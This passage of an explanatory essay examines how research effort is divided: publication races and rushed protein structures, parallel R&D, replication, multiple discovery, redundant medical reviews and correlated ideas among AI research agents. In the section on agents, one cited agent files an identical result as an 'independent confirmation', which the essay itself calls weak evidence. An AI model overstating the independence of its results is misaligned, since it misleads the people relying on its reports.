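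A related effect may matter more in a growing field. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, showed that firms race towards easy projects even when these are less valuable, and also favour difficult projects when they can keep more of the value. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, added that the bias towards quick projects grows with the number of competitors.

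They give the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment drug worth 6, where inventing either one halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, and inventing the drug first gives 11. The example also assumes that the drug is twice as easy to invent and that firms do not mind waiting. With two or three firms, none gains by abandoning the vaccine while the others work on it. With four, a firm that stays on the vaccine expects 3.25 and one that switches to the drug expects 3.35, so the firms will not all stay on the vaccine. Each firm expects only a quarter of the value of the second invention, so it cares more about winning the first race than about which invention comes first.

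Bryan and colleagues fitted their model to data on hundreds of Covid-19 drug projects from January to June 2020, a period they chose because it mostly preceded large government subsidies for vaccines. They estimated that in the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap arose because firms could not capture a vaccine's full social value. Of the 74% gap, only 10.2% remained when Bryan and colleagues assumed that firms could, and they attribute this remainder to racing.

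These figures are among the few attempts to measure a misdirected rush of research, but they depend on the model's estimate of the best allocation, which nobody observed. They are also about firms that sold products, while academic researchers compete mainly for credit. An academic field could still show the same pattern if quick, modest papers earn almost as much credit as slow, important ones. Races may also make papers worse.

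A sudden concentration of effort does not prove that a topic is overcrowded. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that from 1995, patent applications in computing and electronics exceeded those in every other area by an order of magnitude. Much of this concentration was surely a sensible response to new opportunities. Showing that a topic is crowded requires knowing what the last few researchers to join it added and what they could have done elsewhere.

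### Can researchers talk to each other too much?

If researchers in the cascade example could see each other's pilot results, they would nearly always find the better method. But more communication can also lead a whole field to abandon a good method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it to be good.

Suppose an old method works on half of all problems and a new one works on 60%, but nobody knows that yet. Researchers try the new method nine times and drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of their trials. If they pool all nine results, they have a 27% chance of dropping the better method, and they then run no more trials that could reveal the mistake.

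Suppose instead that the nine trials are divided among three groups that do not speak to each other. Each group judges the new method by its own three trials and has a 35% chance of dropping it. But the chance that all three drop it is only about 4%, so at least one group will almost certainly continue and can later show the others what it has found.

Separating groups has a disadvantage when the new method is worse. If the method works on only 40% of problems, there is a 27% chance that the pooled field keeps using it and a 73% chance that at least one of the separate groups does. This mistake is easier to correct than abandoning a good method, because people who use a bad method keep producing evidence against it. Isolation is therefore most useful early on, when a few unlucky results could end a promising line of work. In a mature field that has run hundreds of trials, it mostly delays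 the spread of good results.

Differences in temperament can have a similar effect. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several models including those of Kitcher and Strevens, argues that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences between researchers. A few unusually patient or contrary researchers may keep an alternative approach alive without any change to the credit system.

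Kitcher's model also assumes that scientists know each method's chances of success. Kitcher answered the objection to this assumption by saying that scientists have a rough sense of whether too many or too few people are using a method, and that the exact probabilities are an idealisation of that sense. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both Kitcher's model and Strevens's. Weisberg's alternative, outlined in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, treats possible approaches as points on a landscape, where height represents how much an approach would teach us. Researchers learn about the landscape only by exploring it. If they all stay close to the best result so far, they may climb one hill together and never find a higher one. Some researchers have to try unpromising approaches, and many of them will find nothing.

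### When is it right to converge?

The case for dividing a field weakens as the evidence for one option grows. In Kitcher's model of theory choice, a field should divide its effort between two rival theories if

p u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) u₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and *p* is the greatest chance that a true theory overcomes its current difficulties. The field gains *u*₁ if everyone works on the true theory from the start and loses *u*₁ if everyone works on the false one. It gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if researchers divide between the theories and one clearly wins.

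Suppose *u*₂ is half of *u*₁. When the evidence is 51 to 49, the field should divide if *p* exceeds 4%. When it is 80 to 20, *p* would have to exceed 120%, which is impossible, so everyone should work on the stronger theory. The exact threshold depends on the invented values of *u*₁ and *u*₂, but a field can be right to concentrate on one theory when the evidence strongly favors it.

Convergence also makes sense when a problem still has plenty of useful work left, as the hard problem above did for its ten researchers. If researchers can switch topics without any loss and do not duplicate each other's work, it may be best to put everybody on the most valuable problem and then move them all to the next. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that this holds in Bryan and Lemus's model, and that under those assumptions the overcrowding they describe might not occur. The two papers disagree less about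 how researchers behave than about whether the last person to join a popular topic still adds as much as the first.

Two fields could therefore have the same share of researchers working on one method even if only one of them is overcrowded. To tell which, it helps to know whether late joiners had their own evidence or joined mainly because others had, what they found that the earlier teams would not have, and whether anyone is still testing the alternatives.

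## Does racing to publish first lower quality?

Competition for credit can spread researchers across topics, but it can also make those who share a topic rush. A team that spends another six months checking its result will have a better paper, but it risks a rival publishing first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modeled this trade-off and tested it on protein structures, a rare kind of research whose quality can be scored by computer.

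### When to stop and publish

In the model, two scientists have the same idea, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each invests time and money in starting the project, which may fail. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to let the project mature. Its quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. She picks the time *m* that maximises

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

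*P* is the project's potential, meaning the value of a perfect result, and *Q*(*m*) is the share of that potential the researcher has achieved by time *m*. The first term discounts later rewards at rate *r*. She finishes first with probability π, which falls the longer she waits. She gets a share θ₁ of the credit if she wins and a smaller share, θ₂, if she loses.

Suppose quality reaches 63% of its ceiling after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three, and *r* is 10% a year. A scientist with no possible rival would work for 29 months and reach 91%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that she has a rival, who is equally likely to start at any time up to a year before or after her, and only whoever publishes first gets credit. If each makes the best choice given what the other does, both stop after 14 months, at 70% of the ceiling.

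*P* multiplies the whole expression, so a project's importance alone doesn't give scientists a reason to hurry. But scientists invest more in starting important projects, so they are more likely to face rivals on those projects. The model therefore predicts that scientists complete their most important projects fastest and with the lowest quality.

### How to score a protein structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most use X-ray crystallography, in which they grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals give more detailed data, and spending more time on the fitting can make the model more accurate. Journals require researchers to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018.

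Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality that the archive calculates or checks itself:

- **Resolution** is the smallest distance between layers of the crystal that the X-ray data can distinguish. Below 1.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), researchers can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of single atoms are meaningless.
- **R-free** measures how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that researchers set aside while building it. A perfect model scores 0, and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
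- **Ramachandran outliers** are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that have implausible angles in the model. They usually indicate mistakes.

Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it within three years. They used only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation rankings.

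In a sample of 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, Hill and Stein compared those at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential structures were in a priority race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher among high-potential ones. Teams also finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move a structure of median quality to about the 24th percentile.

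The estimate of speed is less reliable than the estimate of quality. The archive records when a team took its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure, but not how long the team spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step.

### Rushed, or just harder?

Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, even though large proteins are usually harder to solve. This makes it less likely that the gap exists simply because important proteins are harder. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so careless scientists choosing important proteins doesn't fully explain the gap either.

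Their strongest evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. If important proteins are harder to map for some hidden reason, they should be harder for these groups too, so any extra drop in quality on those proteins among other scientists is probably due to competition.

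For low-potential proteins, structural-genomics groups and scientists who compete for priority produced structures of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but by about 0.4 standard deviations more among the scientists who compete for priority. These scientists also hurried on important proteins, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on them.

Hill and Stein think 0.4 is probably an underestimate, because structural-genomics groups may care a little about priority. It could be an overestimate if those groups picked the easier proteins among the important ones. Their structures were smaller on average, but adjusting for size again made little difference.

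Teams whose structures ended up in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but with almost the same quality, which fits the model less well. Hill and Stein reply that an observed race is a poor measure of the competition a team expected, since a team may rush because it fears a rival that doesn't exist. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more races, presumably because of their medical uses, and are no more complex. Teams solved their structures about two months faster, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports the model if competition is the only reason the quality of human structures differs, which nobody can prove.

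Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about hypothetical projects. Those who imagined a project likely to reach a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% among those who imagined one bound for a mid-ranking journal. In a second question, respondents who were told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely.

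The threat of a rival reduced the planned time by about a third, but it lowered a score for planned quality checks by only 3.4%. The reductions were larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. If the answers are honest, researchers would save much of the time by working harder or putting off other projects. But people may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks.

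### What does it cost to repair rushed work?

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but drug designers need more detail. One published guideline sets cutoffs of 2.5 ångströms or better for resolution and 0.25 or lower for R-free. About 35% of structures from the scientists outside structural genomics missed the resolution cutoff, and about 45% missed the R-free cutoff.

Rushing does little harm if others can easily finish the work. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had published a year earlier with only 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work.

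A protein structure is different because improving it usually means growing new crystals. Suppose a team could reach 2.5 ångströms in a year but stops after six months, at 3.0. Another team that wants the better structure has to spend a full year, so the two teams together spend eighteen months on what the first could have done in twelve. The second team's work isn't strictly duplicated, because its result is better, but much of it repeats what the first team did.

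Later teams' improved structures closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. To estimate the cost of this repeated work, Hill and Stein assumed that each improved structure cost as much as a careful first one would have, so the money spent on the rushed structure was wasted. They multiplied the number of repeats by a range of costs per structure. Their main figure was $120,000, based on a report that the archive commissioned.

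| Repeats counted | Number | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Only those outside races that fully improved quality | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |

The range of $1.5 to $8.8 billion covers the whole period since the archive opened in 1971. The estimate in the lower row seems closer to the cost of rushing, since the upper row includes repeats that improved nothing. Even the lower estimate could be too high, because scientists would have solved some structures again anyway as their equipment improved, and an existing structure can make the next one cheaper to solve.

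However, the figures leave out losses from waiting for a better structure, which took 3.1 years on average when somebody did produce one. Hill and Stein give the estimate only as an order of magnitude, and note that the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

### How much do scooped teams lose?

Scientists have more reason to rush if they lose a lot by being scooped. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss with the same archive. Scooped projects are usually hard to find because teams may abandon them without publishing. The archive makes them easier to find because structural biologists deposit their work at about the time they submit a paper, and it stays secret until publication, or for a year if no paper appears.

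Hill and Stein looked for pairs of teams that had both deposited structures of nearly the same protein before either structure became public. They treated each pair as a race, won by the team whose structure came out first. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one race, researchers at Leiden University collected their X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's appeared two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

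On average, scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to lead to a publication and nearly 20% less likely to reach one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the losing paper still got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-takes-all. Most of the citation gap came from differences in which journals published the papers, and between papers in the same journal the gap was only 4%.

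Winning wasn't entirely random. Of the winners, 28% came from a top-50 university, against 22% of the losers, which could have brought the winners more citations anyway. Hill and Stein adjusted for such differences. The two teams' structures were also almost equally good, so lower quality doesn't explain the losers' disadvantage.

In the five years after a race, scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work, and scooped newcomers received 34% fewer. Reputation also affected how citations were divided between the two competing papers. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of them, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

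### Do scientists fear being scooped too much?

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper, and compared their answers with the archive.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

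Only 822 people, 9.1% of those invited, replied, and people who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. But Hill and Stein found similar pessimism when they compared the answers with the races most like the imagined one.

If these beliefs are typical, scientists rush partly because they exaggerate the danger of losing a race. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of a rival, suppose the loser gets 21% fewer citations than the winner and credit follows citations. If both scientists know this, each works for 24 months and reaches a quality of 86%. If both believe the loser gets 59% fewer, they stop after about 18 months, at 79%. Telling them the true figure would recover more than half of the quality lost to the race. In *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 policy brief for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Hill and Stein suggested that narrowing either the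 real gap in credit or the perceived one might reduce rushing.

### The case for racing

Racing can be good for science. The prospect of winning encourages people to work hard on difficult problems, and researchers who fear a rival have a reason to publish their results instead of withholding them. Neither of Hill and Stein's studies measures these benefits, so the billions spent on repairs are a cost of racing but not its net effect.

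Speed sometimes matters more than precision. Vaccine and drug developers made heavy use of the first structure of the coronavirus spike protein, and waiting a few months for a sharper one would have done more harm than good. For a typical important protein, Hill and Stein's figures suggest that competition gets the first structure published about four months earlier. That helps anyone who can use a rough version, but those who need a better one may wait years for it.

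The losing team's work also has some value. Two teams that unknowingly reach the same structure have independently checked each other's results. The Leiden researchers noted that Irvine had found an essentially identical arrangement of the two proteins. Such agreement is stronger evidence than a later replication by someone who already knows the expected answer, although duplicating a whole project is an inefficient way to check results that nobody doubted.

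Teams that learn of a rival earlier can often change course. Hill and Stein examined teams that were scooped after taking their X-ray data but before depositing a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped later. But they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, so some work that began as duplication became a different contribution.

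### Does growth make racing worse?

Early structural biologists had an informal rule against racing. Once a team had crystallised a protein, others usually left that team to solve the structure. According to Hill and Stein, the rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and the number of unsolved structures fell, and researchers became secretive about their projects.

This history suggests that growth can remove a protection against rushing. In the model, growth also lowers quality directly if it makes a given project more likely to have a rival. But Hill and Stein compared projects within one field, not the same field at different sizes. As with accidental duplication, the number of races per project need not rise if the number of projects grows along with the number of teams.

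### Would machine learning show the same pattern?

Hill and Stein extended their survey experiment to nine other fields, from cell biology to social psychology, and received 8,237 replies in all. In nearly every field, researchers who imagined a likely rival planned to finish sooner and do fewer checks. The fields did not include computer science, so the evidence for machine learning is indirect.

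Hill and Stein say their results should carry over to fields where researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by coming second, and improve their work by spending longer on it. Machine learning probably meets the first condition when a new model or method raises obvious questions that many groups can study at once. These groups also start at nearly the same time, which makes them rush more in Hill and Stein's model. Researchers agree much less about which open-ended theoretical work is promising, so there should be less racing to publish it.

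The penalty for coming second is harder to guess in machine learning. In structural biology, most of the penalty comes from which journal accepts the paper. Machine-learning papers can gather citations as preprints, which might help the second team. But if researchers cite whichever preprint they saw first, a week's delay could matter more than it does in structural biology.

Preprints also affect the timing of races. In Hill and Stein's survey for *Scooped!*, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate a preprint, so two finished projects can remain unseen for months. A machine-learning team can claim priority by posting a preprint within days of finishing, which leaves rivals less time to scoop completed work. Preprints also make rushing easier, because they appear before peer review. The team can correct the paper later, but by then others may have built on the first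 version.

The third condition probably holds for much experimental work. Repeating a training run, comparing a method with strong alternatives and searching for bugs all take time, and a hurried team can skip them. If the team shares its code, others may be able to add these checks cheaply, much as another ornithologist could have extended Sibley's survey. But if an expensive training run contains a mistake, someone has to pay for another run.

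Machine learning has no equivalent of R-free. A score on a standard test measures a system's performance but not how carefully its makers ran the experiment. Researchers could use a narrower measure, such as whether a paper's code reproduces its results, and compare a laboratory's papers on crowded questions with its papers on questions that few others are studying. They would need to know how much competition each team expected when it posted its paper. Counting rival preprints afterwards could miss the effect, just as actual races barely predicted the quality of protein structures.

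## When is parallel work useful and when is it waste?

Two teams working on the same problem may be trying different approaches, one may be repeating the other's study to check it, or neither may know that the other exists. Each case takes the resources of two projects, and the value of the second depends mainly on whether it could turn out differently from the first.

### Four attempts at one problem

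Suppose four teams each have a 20% chance of solving a problem. If their outcomes are independent, all four fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so at least one succeeds 59% of the time. If they would all fail for the same reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 20% however many teams join.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose all four approaches work only if a certain compound is stable. There is a 50% chance that it is, in which case each approach has a 40% chance of working. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but together they have only a 44% chance, and no number of similar teams could raise it above 50%. A fifth team of the same kind would add less than 3 percentage points, while one with a 20% chance that didn't depend on the compound would add 11.

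Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied when parallel R&D efforts are worth their cost. Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that they make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. A design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design can still be made to work, but needs $100 million and 50 months. If no prototype is good, the Air Force develops a poor one.

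| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

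Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts."

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson didn't consider building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first was poor. This is the cheapest strategy and also the slowest. In the example, it beats the parallel strategies if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. Scherer adds that working in sequence has a further advantage if people learn something from each attempt that is useful in the next. He also says that parallel attempts become more attractive as the prize grows and each attempt's chance of success shrinks.

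In 1942, American officials backed five methods in parallel for producing the atomic bomb's fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. A few months earlier, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges had looked the most promising. The centrifuges proved unworkable and officials cancelled the planned plant, but diffusion combined with a third method, electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb.

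The Air Force can decide to stop at three prototypes, but nobody decides how many teams in a research field work on the same problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplication among firms, but competition can produce too much of it.

### What does a replication add?

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true. A study of it finds an effect 80% of the time if the claim is true (the study's power) and 5% of the time if it is false (the false-positive rate). Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.05, or 16. One positive result raises the probability from 30% to 87%, a second to 99% and a third to 99.9%.

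The second study is worth doing because a negative result would lower the probability from 87% to 59%, enough to change many decisions. After two positive results, a negative third result would still leave the probability at 96%.

This calculation assumes that the studies' errors are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw, such as a software bug, that gives a positive result whether or not the claim is true. The table compares teams that each face this risk independently with teams that all use the same software, so the flaw affects all of them or none.

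| Positive results in a row | No flaw possible | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 71% |

If one bug could affect all the studies, a second positive result adds little and a third slightly lowers the probability that the claim is true. Sound studies miss a true effect one time in five, so a long unbroken run of positive results starts to suggest a bug. After ten in a row, the probability is only 46%. A team that repeats a study with new data and its own software can therefore add much more than one that runs the same code again.

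Deliberately repeating work can be justified, as a dispute over deworming shows. The World Health Organization and the World Bank recommended regular deworming for children in affected areas. A systematic review, which collects and assesses the existing studies on a question, found no important effect on key outcomes. Many people disputed the finding, so a second group independently reviewed the evidence and reached the same conclusion. *When and how to replicate systematic reviews* uses the case to illustrate the danger of too little replication. The second review could reveal mistakes in the first, though presumably not flaws in the trials that both relied on.

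### How often do two teams make the same discovery?

The sociologist Robert Merton believed that independent discovery was the normal course of science. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning that several people would make them independently if they had the chance. He had 264 historical cases. A 1922 list had 148, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked it as vague about what counts as the same discovery.

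Such lists can't show how common multiple discovery is, because they leave out discoveries that only one team made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a whole population of projects. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the scientists were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. An early version of Hill and Stein's study of scooped structural biologists found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For patents, official disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02%.

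In the same 1966 survey, 63% of scientists said they had been scooped at least once. The two figures are compatible, since someone with a 2.5% risk of being scooped on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

A rate of 3% is far too low to explain the heavy losses that economists attribute to duplication. In the earlier example, where teams pick projects at random, having about six teams for every 100 projects would put more than one team on 3% of the chosen projects. The duplication parameter λ would then be 0.97, while economists' estimates average 0.2. Counts of finished twins miss abandoned projects and partial overlaps, but these probably don't account for the whole difference.

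Important discoveries are more likely to be made by several teams independently. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy estimates that if another team has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years is 54–67%. If the annual chance is 10%, as it might be for an obviously important idea, the chance that it stays unpublished falls to 12%.

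Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, also found that multiple discoveries are unevenly distributed. If they occurred independently at a constant rate, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. In Merton's cases and three other datasets, they found more large groups than this. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their own dataset defines multiple discoveries loosely. It groups papers that replaced the same earlier work in later citations, so it counts Alan Turing and Alonzo Church as making one discovery even though they approached the limits of mathematical proof in very different ways.

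Twin papers may be getting more common in some fields. Mainkar, Vankamamidi and Chandrasekhar (2021) argue that near-identical chemistry papers have appeared more often since 2010, and attribute this to researchers' urge to publish on popular topics. In a prominent AI safety example from 2023, two teams published similar work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for analysing neural networks, within weeks of each other. A field that publishes more papers should also produce more twins, so a rising number doesn't by itself show that the rate has gone up.

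### Merton's defence of duplication

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) warned funders against cutting duplication they considered wasteful, because they see the two teams that solved a problem but usually not the others that tried and failed. If they had funded only one team, a discovery that looked inevitable might have taken years longer. Merton accepted that duplication could be wasteful on routine problems, which almost any competent scientist would solve.

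Merton also pointed out that a published discovery may go unnoticed. Some findings entered general use only after someone else rediscovered them. A second paper gives a finding another chance to be read and helps to confirm it, although Merton noted that scientists sometimes independently make the same error.

Merton suggested looking for the best amount of redundancy, the point where another attempt would no longer noticeably raise the chance of success, but admitted that he didn't know how to calculate it. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the fifth adds about 8 percentage points to the overall chance and the tenth less than 3, so the best number of attempts depends on what a solution is worth. It also depends on how independent the attempts are, which is usually harder to judge.

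### Redundant reviews in medicine

Some of the clearest measurements of excess repetition come from medicine, mainly from counts of systematic reviews and meta-analyses. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. *Quality of systematic reviews and meta‐analyses in dermatology* reports that the number of items in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, rose by 153% between 1991 and 2014, while the number of systematic reviews rose by 2,728% and the number of meta-analyses by 2,635%.

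Some of the growth in meta-analyses was useful, because doctors needed summaries of an expanding literature. But *Insights into systematic reviews and meta-analyses* cites a survey by Siontis and colleagues in which 65% of overlapping meta-analyses added no new outcomes. This figure may overstate the waste, since a new meta-analysis can examine the same outcomes with more recent trials.

Even a single treatment can be reviewed many times over. *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?* examined 169 reviews and 49 meta-analyses of a treatment that sends mild electric currents through the skin to relieve pain. It found many of the reviews unnecessary, and suggested that researchers wrote them partly because they needed publications and could produce them cheaply from a desk.

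*Cemented vs Uncemented hemiarthroplasties for femoral neck fractures* found 11 systematic reviews of whether surgeons should cement a partial hip replacement in place. Six came out in 2019 and 2020. Their overlap score across all 11 was 0.22, which under the standard formula means the average original study was included in about three of the 11 reviews.

When many reviews draw on the same trials, their agreement adds little evidence, as in the example of shared software. Reviews can also introduce new mistakes, so many hurried ones may be less useful than a few careful ones. *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* reports a check of 14 meta-analyses of this heart treatment that found numerous errors in the extraction and analysis of data from the original trials.

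Poor reviews can lead to redundant trials, which cost far more than reviews and expose patients to risk. According to *Redundant trials can be prevented*, some commentators consider low-quality meta-analyses a bigger cause of redundant research than researchers' failure to look at the existing evidence. By the standard in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, a trial is wasteful if the new knowledge it produces can't justify the risks to participants, the researchers' effort and the money. If earlier trials have shown that a drug works, another comparison with a placebo can needlessly leave some patients without an effective treatment.

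### How alike are AI research agents?

AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments make parallel attempts much easier to organise. A laboratory can start a hundred copies of an agent in an afternoon. But if the copies propose the same ideas and make the same mistakes, running a hundred may be little more useful than running one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

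n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth only 1.3. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth almost five.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of language models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

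However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can't pick out a right answer that only one model gives, but a reliable way of checking answers could. If agents are writing software and can test whether it works, one success in a hundred attempts is enough. Correlated errors do more damage in research where nobody can easily tell which answer is right.

Similar ideas limit what agents can discover even when their results are easy to check. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on published papers. For 50 materials-science papers, using models from different companies added only a little variety. Their hypotheses had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model.

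*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers in the same research areas. The agents' ideas scored 0.554 on a measure of breadth, 7.5% below the human papers' 0.599. Comparing ideas across different language models raised the score only to 0.570. The gap is modest, but it could matter more if many laboratories take their ideas from the same few models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that individual ideas can look novel while the whole pool becomes narrower.

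Agents also repeat each other's experiments. In one test in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve the training of a small language model without seeing one another's work. Within their first two experiments, five of them found that halving the data processed in each training step helped. The agents spent about a third of their budget on duplicates. Those that made further progress then went in different directions, so they were most alike at the start, when the next step was most obvious.

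Agents that share their results can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while working on libexpat, a program for reading structured text files. Two of them made the same change about two minutes apart and got identical scores. One filed its result as an independent confirmation. It then posted a note claiming the next direction so that others would avoid it, but work overlapped again because an agent would see the claim only if it reread the right note.

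Copies of one model can reach different results. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) ran eight agents with the same model and starting point on one task, and their best scores levelled off at substantially different values. Chance differences early in a run may send agents down separate paths. Running several copies can therefore be useful, especially when someone can score the results and keep the best. But adding more copies does not guarantee more variety. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) suggests that the clustering of ideas may be a basic property of current models, which extra agents alone won't remove.

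### Four questions about a second study

A reader can judge most cases of parallel work by asking four questions:

1. **Did the second team know of the first?** If it did, it should be able to say why the repeat was worth doing. If it didn't, the teams may have lacked a way to find each other, such as a registry of planned studies. Ignorance alone doesn't make the second result useless, because two teams that don't know of each other can still provide an honest check.
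2. **Could its errors differ?** A team with new data, its own software or a different method can catch mistakes that the first team couldn't. The libexpat agent's "independent confirmation" was weak evidence because both agents ran on the same AI system and made the same change.
3. **Was the answer still in doubt?** The evidence that matters is what was available when the second team started. In the replication example, a repeat was well worth doing at 87% but would have had little value at 99.9%, unless a mistake would have been extremely costly.
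4. **Did both teams publish?** Suppose five teams test the claim from that example, one gets a positive result, and the other four get negative results and publish nothing. A reader who sees only the positive paper would put the probability that the claim is true at 87%. Someone who had seen all five results would put it at about 1%.

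## Do large fields advance more slowly?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that when a field publishes too many papers a year, researchers don't notice one another's best findings, which wastes effort even if no work is duplicated. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. In the subjects and years with the most papers, citations went disproportionately to a few papers that were already famous, and new papers rarely joined this most-cited group, the field's canon.

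### How could more papers slow a field down?

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is that overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each new paper on its merits and instead ask how it relates to papers they already know. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper, and they avoid ideas that are hard to present that way. Nearly every new paper then cites the famous papers, regardless of its content.

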